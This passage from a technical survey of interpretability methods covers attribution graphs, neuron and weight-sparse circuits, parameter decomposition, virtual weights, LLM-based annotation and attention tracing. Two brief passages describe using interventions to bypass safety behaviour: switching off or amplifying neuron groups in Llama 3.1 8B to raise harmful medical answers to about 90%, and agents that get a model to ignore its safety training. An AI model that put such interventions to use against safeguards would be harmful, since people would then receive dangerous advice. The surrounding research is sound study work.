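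On sentences that test subject-verb agreement, such as "The secretaries near the cars", about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form. But when Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges between them to reproduce more than 80% of that preference. The circuit is therefore sparse in neurons but not in edges, and a graph of that size is too large for anyone to read.

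The team also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. From the 257 neurons in the automatic trace, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had generated in earlier work, and sorted them into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups match the ones that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had found in Haiku. Scaling the activations of a group changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model answer with the capitals of other states. Intervening on one "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the team's 50 questions of this type. These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons matter, but they provide little evidence about the other 234.

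Neuron graphs have no reconstruction errors and need no transcoder. Neurons and transcoder features may also overlap substantially. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that nearly half of the active features in late layers track a single neuron, so much of what a transcoder adds in those layers is a new label for an existing neuron.

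### Circuits in models with few weights

In Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, an edge is a single nonzero weight, so it needs no attribution method. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one point where a component reads from or writes to a single dimension of the residual stream.

The OpenAI team trained these models by setting all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero after each training step. The share of nonzero weights started at 100% and fell gradually to the target. The team wrote 20 simple Python tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, a pruning algorithm learned which nodes to keep, searching for the smallest circuit that still reached a fixed loss. Circuits from the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model that predicted its training text equally well.

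The circuit for closing lists has only 7 nodes and 4 edges in its simplified form. Another circuit determines whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string, and therefore whether `.add` or `+=` should follow. One head copies the name `current` onto the token `set()` where the program defines the variable. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that token and copies the type. The team interpreted three circuits, each of which took a researcher roughly a day. The team doubts that anyone could have found the last two without task-specific data, because their parts have too many other connections.

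A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as a dense model of the same ability. Wider models are more capable and have smaller circuits, but the team could not scale past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They expect that such models will never match frontier models.

To learn about ordinary models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. In one test, they switched the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from double to single, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both results are preliminary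 and come from four-layer models.

Later work has made these models bigger and easier to inspect. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models of about 416 million parameters to predict proof steps in the formal language Lean. At most 90% of their weights are zero, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, unlike in dense models. Neuronpedia offers a viewer with automatic labels for the neurons and residual channels, such as "for loop and its iterable". *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studies a model of the same name, a model of children's stories with a sparse neuron basis. After a first worked example, the paper extracts circuits for 15 more prompts. For 14 of them, at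 most 50 neurons kept 95% of the probability of the right word, and the median was 12.

However, Drori repeated the weight-sparse training and found that the resulting small circuits can be unfaithful to the model's computation.

### Pieces of the weight matrices

Parameter decomposition aims to extract similarly small parts from a model that wasn't trained to be sparse. It splits the model's weight matrices into pieces that add up to the originals. The first such method needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method that needed less compute but still only worked on small models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied VPD, a later version from the interpretability company Goodfire, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

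VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Each subcomponent $u_c v_c^{\top}$ reads from the activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ should be small and unnecessary. For every token, a separate network estimates the causal importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between $g_c$ and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A subcomponent with importance 1 is therefore always left at full strength, while one with importance 0 can be scaled down by any amount or removed.

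Some of these multipliers are random, and an adversary chooses others to do as much damage as possible. The adversary helps when subcomponents cancel out. Suppose one adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a simple ablation would count both as unnecessary. The adversary removes only one, which shifts the logit by 5, so VPD must treat both as important. The same requirement rules out a lookup table with one invented subcomponent per training text, because the subcomponents for other texts would interfere when the adversary switched them on. If the requirement held fully, researchers could merge the explanations of two prompts, and the combined set of subcomponents would still explain both.

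The trained decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents overall, and an average token needs 205. But keeping only the important ones raises the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. The adversary also still succeeds if it runs for long enough. It had moved the output by a KL divergence of 0.8 after 20 optimisation steps and 25 after 160.

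The edges between subcomponents are again gradients times activations, with an extra factor for the importance of the source. On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The graph for this prediction has 150 subcomponents. One path carries the femaleness of "princess" to the next position through attention in the last layer, while another detects the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. Pruning without the adversary leaves six subcomponents, which lie on these two paths and raise the probability of "her" to 0.895. When the adversary varies the subcomponents left out of this small graph, the probability drops below 0.0005. The same test on the larger graph lowers it only to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the earlier circuit literature has the same problem, since it selected small subgraphs without such a test.

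VPD also splits the query and key matrices, so it can help explain why a head attends where it does, which an attribution graph with frozen attention cannot. In layer 1, for example, a query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacts with a key subcomponent for the word "it". Together they detect phrases like "it is", mostly through one head and less through a second. They sometimes also link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

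Researchers can edit a subcomponent directly because it is part of the weights. The team changed the output direction of one subcomponent so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. They chose this task because it looked easy, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. VPD reconstructs the model better than transcoders do with the same number of active parts when each method uses its usual training objective, but this advantage disappears when the objectives match. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) has since applied parameter decomposition to models as large as Qwen-3-8b.

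### Weights between features, for every prompt

A map of all the weights between features would remove the need to trace one prompt at a time. These are called virtual weights, because the model doesn't store them anywhere. For a source feature $s$ that writes the vector $d_s$ and a later feature $t$ that reads along $e_t$,

$$V_{st} = d_s^{\top} e_t.$$

A map of the weights between features shows the part of each attribution graph edge that stays the same for every prompt. In a large model, millions of features share a few thousand dimensions, and this superposition fills the map with weights between unrelated features. Attribution graphs avoid most of this interference because a feature that is inactive on the prompt has no edges.

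One correction multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how active the two features are together. Ameisen and colleagues call their version target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st},$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large body of text. Suppose two source features both have a virtual weight of 2 to the same target. One has an activation of 0.5 whenever the target is active, and the other is never active at the same time. Their corrected weights are 1 and 0. The correction makes the map depend on the text as well as the weights, so it describes what typically happens rather than what holds for every possible prompt. It can also erase real inhibition. If a feature always switches its target off, the two are never active together and the corrected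 weight is 0.

It was unclear how much of a real model consists of interference until Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured it in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder plus an error term and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave 331 million weights, more than a hundred times the model's parameter count.

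They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the output probabilities:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists the amounts that the weight adds to each logit and the variance uses the model's output probabilities $p$. A weight that adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5 scores 0.125. If the token has a probability of 0.001, the same weight scores about 0.0005, because other paths have already ruled that token out. Helpfulness is the amount by which the model's loss rises when the weight is gone. It is negative if the model does better without it.

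The token "IN" is a clear example of interference. Its largest virtual weight to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only do harm. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead moves it far down the list and moves sensible continuations in capitals up. But for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest raw weights were already the useful ones.

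Raw weights can be misleading, as a feature for line breaks shows. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but input from the same positions through attention mostly cancels them. The weight from the line-break token is small. The feature works because attention sends similar input to line breaks and other whitespace, and strong negative weights then block the other whitespace. Sorting by effectiveness reveals those negative weights.

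Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (natural-log units), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. That still leaves tens of millions of weights for a single layer. A better score seems unlikely to solve this, since nearly half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that a readable global map requires a better set of units than tokens and transcoder features. They expect the subcomponents from parameter decomposition to interfere with each other in the same way.

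### Readouts in words

Some tools put an activation into words without tracing its connections. The simplest, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens the vector promotes. Others use a language model to describe an activation in sentences. These readouts are quick to read and might reveal that a model represents "Texas" while it processes a question about Dallas, but they don't show where that information came from or whether the answer depends on it.

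Even a correct readout of every part of a model can leave its output unexplained. In the one-layer model, Turner and colleagues applied the logit lens to the three paths that contribute to the next token after "ACETYLCHOLIN". The top token is "Mrs" for the direct path from the current token, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. The model correctly predicts "E", which is not the top token for any path but gets a fairly high score from all of them.

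| Kind of trace | Nodes | Edges | Coverage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | transcoder features, tokens, error nodes | linear effects with frozen attention | one prompt | training a transcoder for each model |
| ACDC or edge attribution patching | attention heads, MLP layers | contributions that affect the task when patched | the prompts of one task | one run per edge for ACDC, a few passes for the gradient version |
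| Neuron graph | MLP neurons | gradient estimates | one prompt or a set of prompts | hundreds of neurons to interpret |
| Weight-sparse circuit | neurons and single channels | nonzero weights | one task in a specially trained model | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for the same ability |
| Parameter decomposition | rank-one pieces of weight matrices | gradient estimates | pieces for the whole model, graphs for one prompt | training a decomposition, and a loss of accuracy |
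| Virtual weights | features, tokens, positions, outputs | fixed weights between them | every prompt, before any correction for co-activation | interference, and millions of weights per layer |
| Readout in words | single activations | none | one activation at a time | no account of the steps in between |

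## How much work does it take to turn a trace into a readable explanation?

Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and its features are unlabelled. An analyst has to label the features, group those with similar roles into supernodes, leave out the rest and draw a diagram of the supernodes. Each step involves judgement and loses some information. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites an estimate that this work can take one to two hours per graph.

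### From features to a diagram

The analyst labels each feature from the example texts and output tokens that the interface shows for it. Features in early layers are often easy to label because they respond to one word or a few related ones. Many features in late layers are also easy because they promote a particular token, and analysts give them names like "say Austin". Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract, so the analyst may also have to look at their connections. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

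A feature's role on one prompt may differ from what it mostly responds to. When Gemma-2 2B processes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one of the active features is for "capital" in the financial sense, as in texts about loans and capital markets. The analyst has to decide whether it belongs with the features for capital cities or is irrelevant here. Ameisen and colleagues faced a similar choice with a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport. They put one feature in the "Michael Jordan" group even though it is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name, and the finished diagram shows only the group's label.

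A single prompt can also suggest the wrong label for a feature. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a Gemma feature that is active on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt, so it looks like a feature for that word. In other sentences it was most active on "is", "the" or "as" directly before "capital", which makes "say capital" a better label.

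Grouping depends even more on the analyst's purpose. The research model 18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of its features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treat them as a unit because only the initial D matters for the acronym and all three promote the same later features. On a prompt about capitalisation, the same grouping could hide relevant differences in case. The team grouped features by the texts that activate them, by the tokens they promote or by their edges, depending on the claim they were making. They also tried clustering algorithms, but none could produce all the groupings they needed.

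A grouping chosen to illustrate a claim is not independent evidence for it. To limit this problem, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues fix their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention.

The final diagram leaves out most of the graph. At the threshold that Birardi and Paulo used, the Gemma graph for the Dallas prompt has 1,182 features. A handmade diagram for the same prompt on Neuronpedia has 21, in five groups. Its completeness is 0.70, but only 30% of the influence from the prompt tokens to the output passes through the grouped features, and the diagram does not explain the rest.

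### How often the work pays off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they note that this share is hard to quantify precisely. Their published case studies are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If failed graphs take as long as successful ones, at one to two hours each, a satisfying explanation takes four to eight hours on average, not counting any experiments to check it.

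A good way to check a label is to swap one group of features for another. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

Swapping the model's answer for a chosen new one is more convincing than only suppressing the original, because suppressing an answer is easy. Birardi and Paulo compared labelled features with random ones, matched in number and layer, on four sets of questions. In three of the four, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did but rarely produced the intended new answer. Suppression alone is therefore weak evidence that the labels are correct.

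### Grouping features by their behaviour

Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, first appeared in November 2025 and replaces the analyst's case-by-case decisions with fixed rules. For each prompt, a language model writes four or five related sentences, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". A program records where each feature is active in them and assigns it a role:

- A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the sentences stands for that word.
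- A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks mainly on function words, such as "is" or "the", becomes a "say X" feature, named after a nearby content word.
- A feature whose activity is spread across the sentence stands for a relationship, such as "containing".
- Most of the remaining features stand for a broader concept.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. On the Dallas prompt, the rules put 458 features into eight supernodes. These have a completeness of 0.83, and 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through them. Both figures are higher than those for the human diagram, but the supernodes contain more than 20 times as many features. Anyone can check which rule put a feature in its supernode. The thresholds still involve human judgement, because Birardi and Paulo adjusted them on trial circuits. They did not measure how much the results depend on the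 thresholds.

The test used the groups to try to change the answer for each of the other 49 states to Austin. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human ones for 38. Random features never succeeded, and features chosen only by influence succeeded for at most six states. The comparison with human labels is only partial, because people had labelled only the Dallas graph, so even the "human" swaps used automatic groups for the original state.

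Across all pairs of states, 72.8% of swaps worked. The rate was 77.8% for questions about which author created a character, 41.7% for the founders of companies and only 18.9% for the first names of painters. These rates were raised by a search that covered seven combinations of groups for each pair and, where the standard strength failed, other strengths. The same search with random features succeeded at most 7.6% of the time, so the search alone doesn't explain the successes. But someone who applied the groups at one fixed setting should expect lower rates.

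In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the same steps for neurons. They argue that the passages on which a neuron is most active can be a poor guide to what activates it, because the cause may lie far back in the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained neurons well only in the first three layers. ADAG therefore lists, for each neuron on each prompt, how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token.

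Let $a$ be the cosine similarity of two neurons' input lists and $c$ the cosine similarity of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. The similarity of the neurons on that prompt is then

$$s = \frac{2ac}{a+c}.$$

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with $a = 0.9$, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Then $c = 0$ and $s = 0$, so the method tends to keep them apart. If $s$ were the ordinary average of $a$ and $c$, it would be 0.45, and the method might group the two neurons together. Their effects would then partly cancel out when someone changed the whole group. ADAG averages $s$ over the prompts on which both neurons appear, and a clustering algorithm forms the groups. The researchers still choose the number of groups by hand, for example 64 for a set of questions about capitals.

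To label a group, one language model proposes a description, and another uses it to predict the numbers in the lists. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true numbers. On eight groups that people had formed for the Dallas prompt, an expert's descriptions of what activates each group scored 0.78 on average, and the language model's scored 0.77. For descriptions of each group's effects on the output, the expert scored 0.65 and the language model 0.81. The language model had an advantage, though, because the team kept the highest-scoring of its 20 attempts.

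### Language models as annotators

Patel and colleagues used a much simpler method, giving GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI language model, five example texts for each feature and the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and asking for a short description. The model then sorted the descriptions into supernodes, starting with the 50 most influential features, and cleaned up the result in a final pass. They did not give it the features' layers, their positions in the prompt or the edges between them. Processing a graph with 40 to 80 features cost about 5 cents, and one with about 585 cost about 60 cents.

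The test set was 15 Gemma graphs that people had already annotated for circuit-tracer. In one test, a language model read a supernode's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the supernode. It was right 67% of the time for the human groups, 81% for automatic groups of similar size, and 22% for random groups. In a second test, it had to find the five texts out of ten that activate features in the group, and the human and automatic groups both scored about 82%. Other language models gave roughly the same ranking when used as judges.

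These scores measure how well the features in a group fit together, but a group can be coherent without explaining anything. Patel and colleagues found this when they ran the same procedure on about 200 addition problems. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. Of the 1,885 supernodes that GPT-5 mini produced for Gemma, only 12 had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. About two thirds named symbols in the prompt, such as "plus sign". Yet on 20 of these graphs, the judge picked the right feature 87% of the time. All the judges were language models, so the scores do not show whether seeing the diagram helps a person predict the model's behaviour.

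The procedure did much better on questions like the one about Dallas, finding a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 cases. GPT-5 mini was given the prompt and Gemma's most likely answers. It could presumably infer the intermediate step, such as Texas for Dallas, and so could have applied the expected label to vague features. However, the supernodes do contain features that affect the answer, because suppressing them made the correct answer less likely and doubling their activity made it more likely.

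The instructions to GPT-5 mini also determine what it can find. One forbids groups for grammatical patterns "under any circumstances", which keeps a diagram about state capitals tidy. But the mechanism is grammatical in three of the 15 test prompts, including "The keys on the cabinet", which test whether the model continues with "is" or "are".

When annotation takes little work, researchers can search for interesting graphs instead of choosing prompts in advance. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for unfinished sentences from Wikipedia and had another language model rate them. They looked at ten themselves and found two interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". This suggests planning, but the team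 did not test it with an intervention.

### Using the groups to answer a question

A group of neurons can be useful even if nobody fully understands it, as long as changing it has a known effect. Arora and colleagues applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous medical advice. In the prompt, the user complains about "ridiculous" earlier advice, has five pills left and is in a hurry. Without intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful. Switching off a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the harmful share to 88%, but the share of incoherent answers also rose, from 5% to 21%. Doubling the activity of a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised the harmful share to 90%.

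For two of the five groups that the team reports, an operator who trusted the label would have expected the opposite of what happened when the group was switched off. Switching off "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful answers more common, but they disappeared. Harmful answers should have become less common without "unsafe pill advice framing", but their share doubled to 56%. The intervention results would have been just as useful if the groups had been numbered instead of named.

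*Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, answers questions about a model without producing a diagram. Language model agents receive a question in plain English, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features, and follow the edges of an attribution graph to find an answer. They can also change features to test an idea. The system matched or beat specialised methods that do not use the graph on three tasks, which were detecting spurious features, extracting knowledge that a model had been fine-tuned to hide, and getting a model to ignore its safety training. These tasks set a more practical standard than the coherence of a group, because each can be scored by its outcome. Where the system only matches a method without a graph, though, building the graph needs another justification, such as the system's ability to handle all three tasks without fine-tuning.

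### The dispute over how readable networks are

Much of the work above exists because researchers believed that single neurons were too muddled to interpret. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped establish this belief, challenged it on 15 October 2026 in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". In 2023, while at OpenAI, he interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. With newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

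Cammarata's argument starts from a well-known neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took the neuron as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts into one unit. He says both images contain a V-shaped contour, and the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. He thinks neurons typically start with one concept and acquire related ones during training. For example, a neuron in a language model responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself".

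He also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model. It counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and finds that roughly 90% of these sides have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Some OpenAI employees called the essay historic. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers it a solid contribution but rejects the idea that the readable share has jumped from 1.7% to 90%, because the two figures are not comparable.

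Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI...* He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the examples still look like mixtures. This objection matters because almost any set of images has something in common if the description is broad enough. A stricter test would check whether the description predicts which new inputs activate the neuron and which do not. Cammarata gives some examples of this kind, such as the neuron for pointed shapes, which does not respond to a snail's shell or a dobermann's face. He had announced a technical companion paper, but it had not appeared when IBTimes UK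 reported on the dispute.

Patel and colleagues have weak evidence for the opposite view. When they ran their annotation procedure on Gemma's neurons instead of transcoder features, GPT-5 mini placed only 22% of the neurons in a supernode, compared with 60% of the features. They take this as a sign that many neurons do not represent a clean concept. But their neuron graphs had about 150 nodes and their feature graphs about 45, so the neuron graphs probably included more nodes that hardly mattered. The procedure also leaves out any node that seems irrelevant to the prompt, even if its meaning is clear.

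Nanda's other objection would hold even if Cammarata were right about most neurons. Knowing each neuron's main function does not guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless could contribute to something dangerous in combination with others. The value of detailed reverse-engineering for ruling out dangerous behaviour depends on how large this gap is. Readable neurons would remove the need to train a transcoder and make labels more trustworthy, but labels already cost only cents. In the addition graphs, GPT-5 mini failed to identify how the model adds even though it had coherent groups of features to work with.

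## Which parts of the computation do the traces leave out?

An attribution graph leaves out why attention heads attended where they did, what was in the part of each MLP output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and which features were inactive. Better labels cannot recover this information. The graph shows reconstruction failures as error nodes, but it does not mark the missing attention or the inactive features, so a reader cannot tell from the graph whether they mattered.

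### Why attention looked where it did

The method freezes attention patterns, so its graphs cannot explain them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier name to "say Sally" features and to the output. It shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word rather than another. Researchers had already explained how transformers with only two attention layers make this choice. One attention head marks "Sally" as a word that came after "Aunt". A later one, called an induction head, attends from the second "Aunt" to the marked word and copies it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as a regression from this older work.

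The gap is more serious when the mechanism is not already known. In another example, Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C, and it answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but a guess of B could have produced much the same graph. The team later found three features that are active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that they were crucial to the answer.

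Frozen attention can also make a word look unimportant. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has almost no influence on the output "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly because it affects attention patterns.

The scores that measure how much a graph depends on error nodes do not detect this omission. A model with only attention layers has no MLPs and therefore no error nodes, so its graph for the Aunt Sally text would get a perfect score even though it would show only that the model copied the name. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose case studies in which attention was not the crux, and that in many other cases the omission makes their graphs essentially useless.

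### Tracing attention to pairs of features

A head's attention is harder to explain than a feature's activation because it depends on two positions at once. With $x_q$ for the residual stream at the current position and $x_k$ for the stream at the position the head might read, the score before the softmax is

$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Now write each vector as a sum of features, $x_q = \sum_i a_i v_i$ and $x_k = \sum_j b_j v_j$, leaving aside biases and reconstruction errors. Then

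$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j.$$

Each term in the attention score belongs to a pair of features. If a query feature with activation 2 and a key feature with activation 3 interact with a weight of 1, the pair adds 6 to the score. Turning off either feature removes all 6, so there is no natural way to divide the 6 between them. The drawback is that there are many pairs to track. With 200 active features at each position, one head has 40,000 pairs for just two positions.

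Four months after the original method appeared, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this formula in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They listed the pairs that contribute most to a head's score and calculated how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph.

Heads are hard to credit in a transcoder graph because information can pass through a chain of heads between one feature and the next. With 16 heads per layer and five layers in between, there are 17⁵ or about 1.4 million routes (one of the heads or none at each layer), even before counting the positions along the way. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders, and drew edges only between adjacent layers. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

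$$a_s a_t \big(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\, \alpha_h,$$

where $O_h V_h$ is the head's OV matrix and $\alpha_h$ is the attention it pays from the position of $t$ to the position of $s$. This repair has a cost. Edges that run through an MLP are no longer linear, so they may be hard to interpret or hold only for inputs very close to the prompt. The team also tried two ways of adding attention features to transcoder graphs, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated.

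On the Aunt Sally text, the heads that carry "Sally" forward combine two heuristics, attending to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads supply the information that Sally is an aunt. These earlier heads' scores at the first "Sally" come mostly from "first name" features on the query side and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side.

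To test this account, the team removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the important heads and left them in place everywhere else. Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The intervention had to cover 3% to 10% of the heads, probably because other heads take over when some stop attending. When the team froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

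For the question about the war, the relevant heads' scores depend on "correct answer" features on the key side. The heads tend to attend to correct answers anyway, but more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The team suppressed these features at option B and added them at A or C, and takes the resulting change in the answer as confirmation of the mechanism. It is still unclear how Haiku recognises 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to draw on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hide most of what arrives from other positions.

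Including the attention heads sometimes changes the explanation a trace gives. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the question says red. In both cases, features on the word "banana" feed the decision, but they don't clearly explain why the answers differ. The difference is in which heads carry the information. One set attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they clash. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the one in the question. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

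The list of pairs explains a head's score at one position, but attention depends on how that score compares with the scores at other positions. If there are only two positions, a score of 5 gets 98% of the attention when the other score is 1, but only 50% when the other score is also 5. A head may therefore attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the score of another word. The method also calculates the pairs for the other words, but so far someone has to look through them by hand.

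Another approach replaces the attention layers with sparse units, much as transcoders replace MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes one such replacement, called Lorsa. Combined with transcoders in a two-layer transformer, Lorsa produced a clear graph of induction, but the model was too weak to show much else. The OpenMOSS group has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia now generates graphs from one of these for Qwen3-1.7B. Attention units have their own nodes in these graphs, and clicking on one shows the query and key features that make it attend from one position to another.

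Training transcoders for queries and keys is awkward because much of the variation in attention scores has no effect. The forum post *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* points out that the softmax turns all low scores into almost no attention, whatever their exact values. A dictionary that tries to rebuild the full queries and keys wastes capacity on differences between low scores. The post instead proposes training a pair of dictionaries, one for queries and one for keys, to rebuild only the dimensions that most affect the attention pattern.

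None of these repairs seems to have become standard yet. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes attribution graphs as using the original model's attention with fixed patterns. Users of *circuit-tracer* have to allow for the same limit, since transcoder graphs often miss features relevant to attention, according to the paper documenting the tool.

### What the transcoder cannot reconstruct

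The largest cross-layer transcoder for 18L has a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers. The largest one for Haiku has an error of 21.7%. On average, 88 features are active per token in 18L and 235 in Haiku.

Without error corrections, the replacement model matches 18L's top token on only half of the test prompts. This figure does not apply to Haiku, and even for 18L it could well be higher on ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues left out the many easy tokens that 18L predicted with at least 80% confidence.

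Since error nodes guarantee a match on the traced prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph is explanation: completeness, which also guides pruning, and the replacement score. For each node $t$ that receives input, let $I_t$ be its influence on the output and $\epsilon_t$ the share of its input that comes from error nodes. Let $T$ be the influence of all prompt tokens on the output, along all paths, and $E$ the influence of all error nodes. Then

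$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1-\epsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}, \qquad \text{replacement score} = \frac{T}{T+E}.$$

Completeness counts the explained share of each node's input, weighted by the node's influence, while the replacement score counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. Suppose a token feeds feature $p$, $p$ feeds feature $q$, and $q$ alone feeds the output. Half of the input to $p$ and half of the input to $q$ come from error nodes. The output and $q$ each have an influence of 1, and $p$ has an influence of 0.5, so completeness is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 2.5 = 0.7. Only a quarter of the influence traces back to the token, so the replacement score is 0.25. If a cross-layer transcoder merges $p$ and $q$ into one feature that gets half of its input from errors, completeness rises only to 0.75, but the replacement score doubles to 0.5.

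Real graphs can show the same pattern. For one prompt, the pruned graph of 18L has a completeness of 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, but the replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37. So high completeness, such as the 0.95 that Draye and colleagues report for Llama-3.2-1B, doesn't measure how much of an output can be traced back to the prompt.

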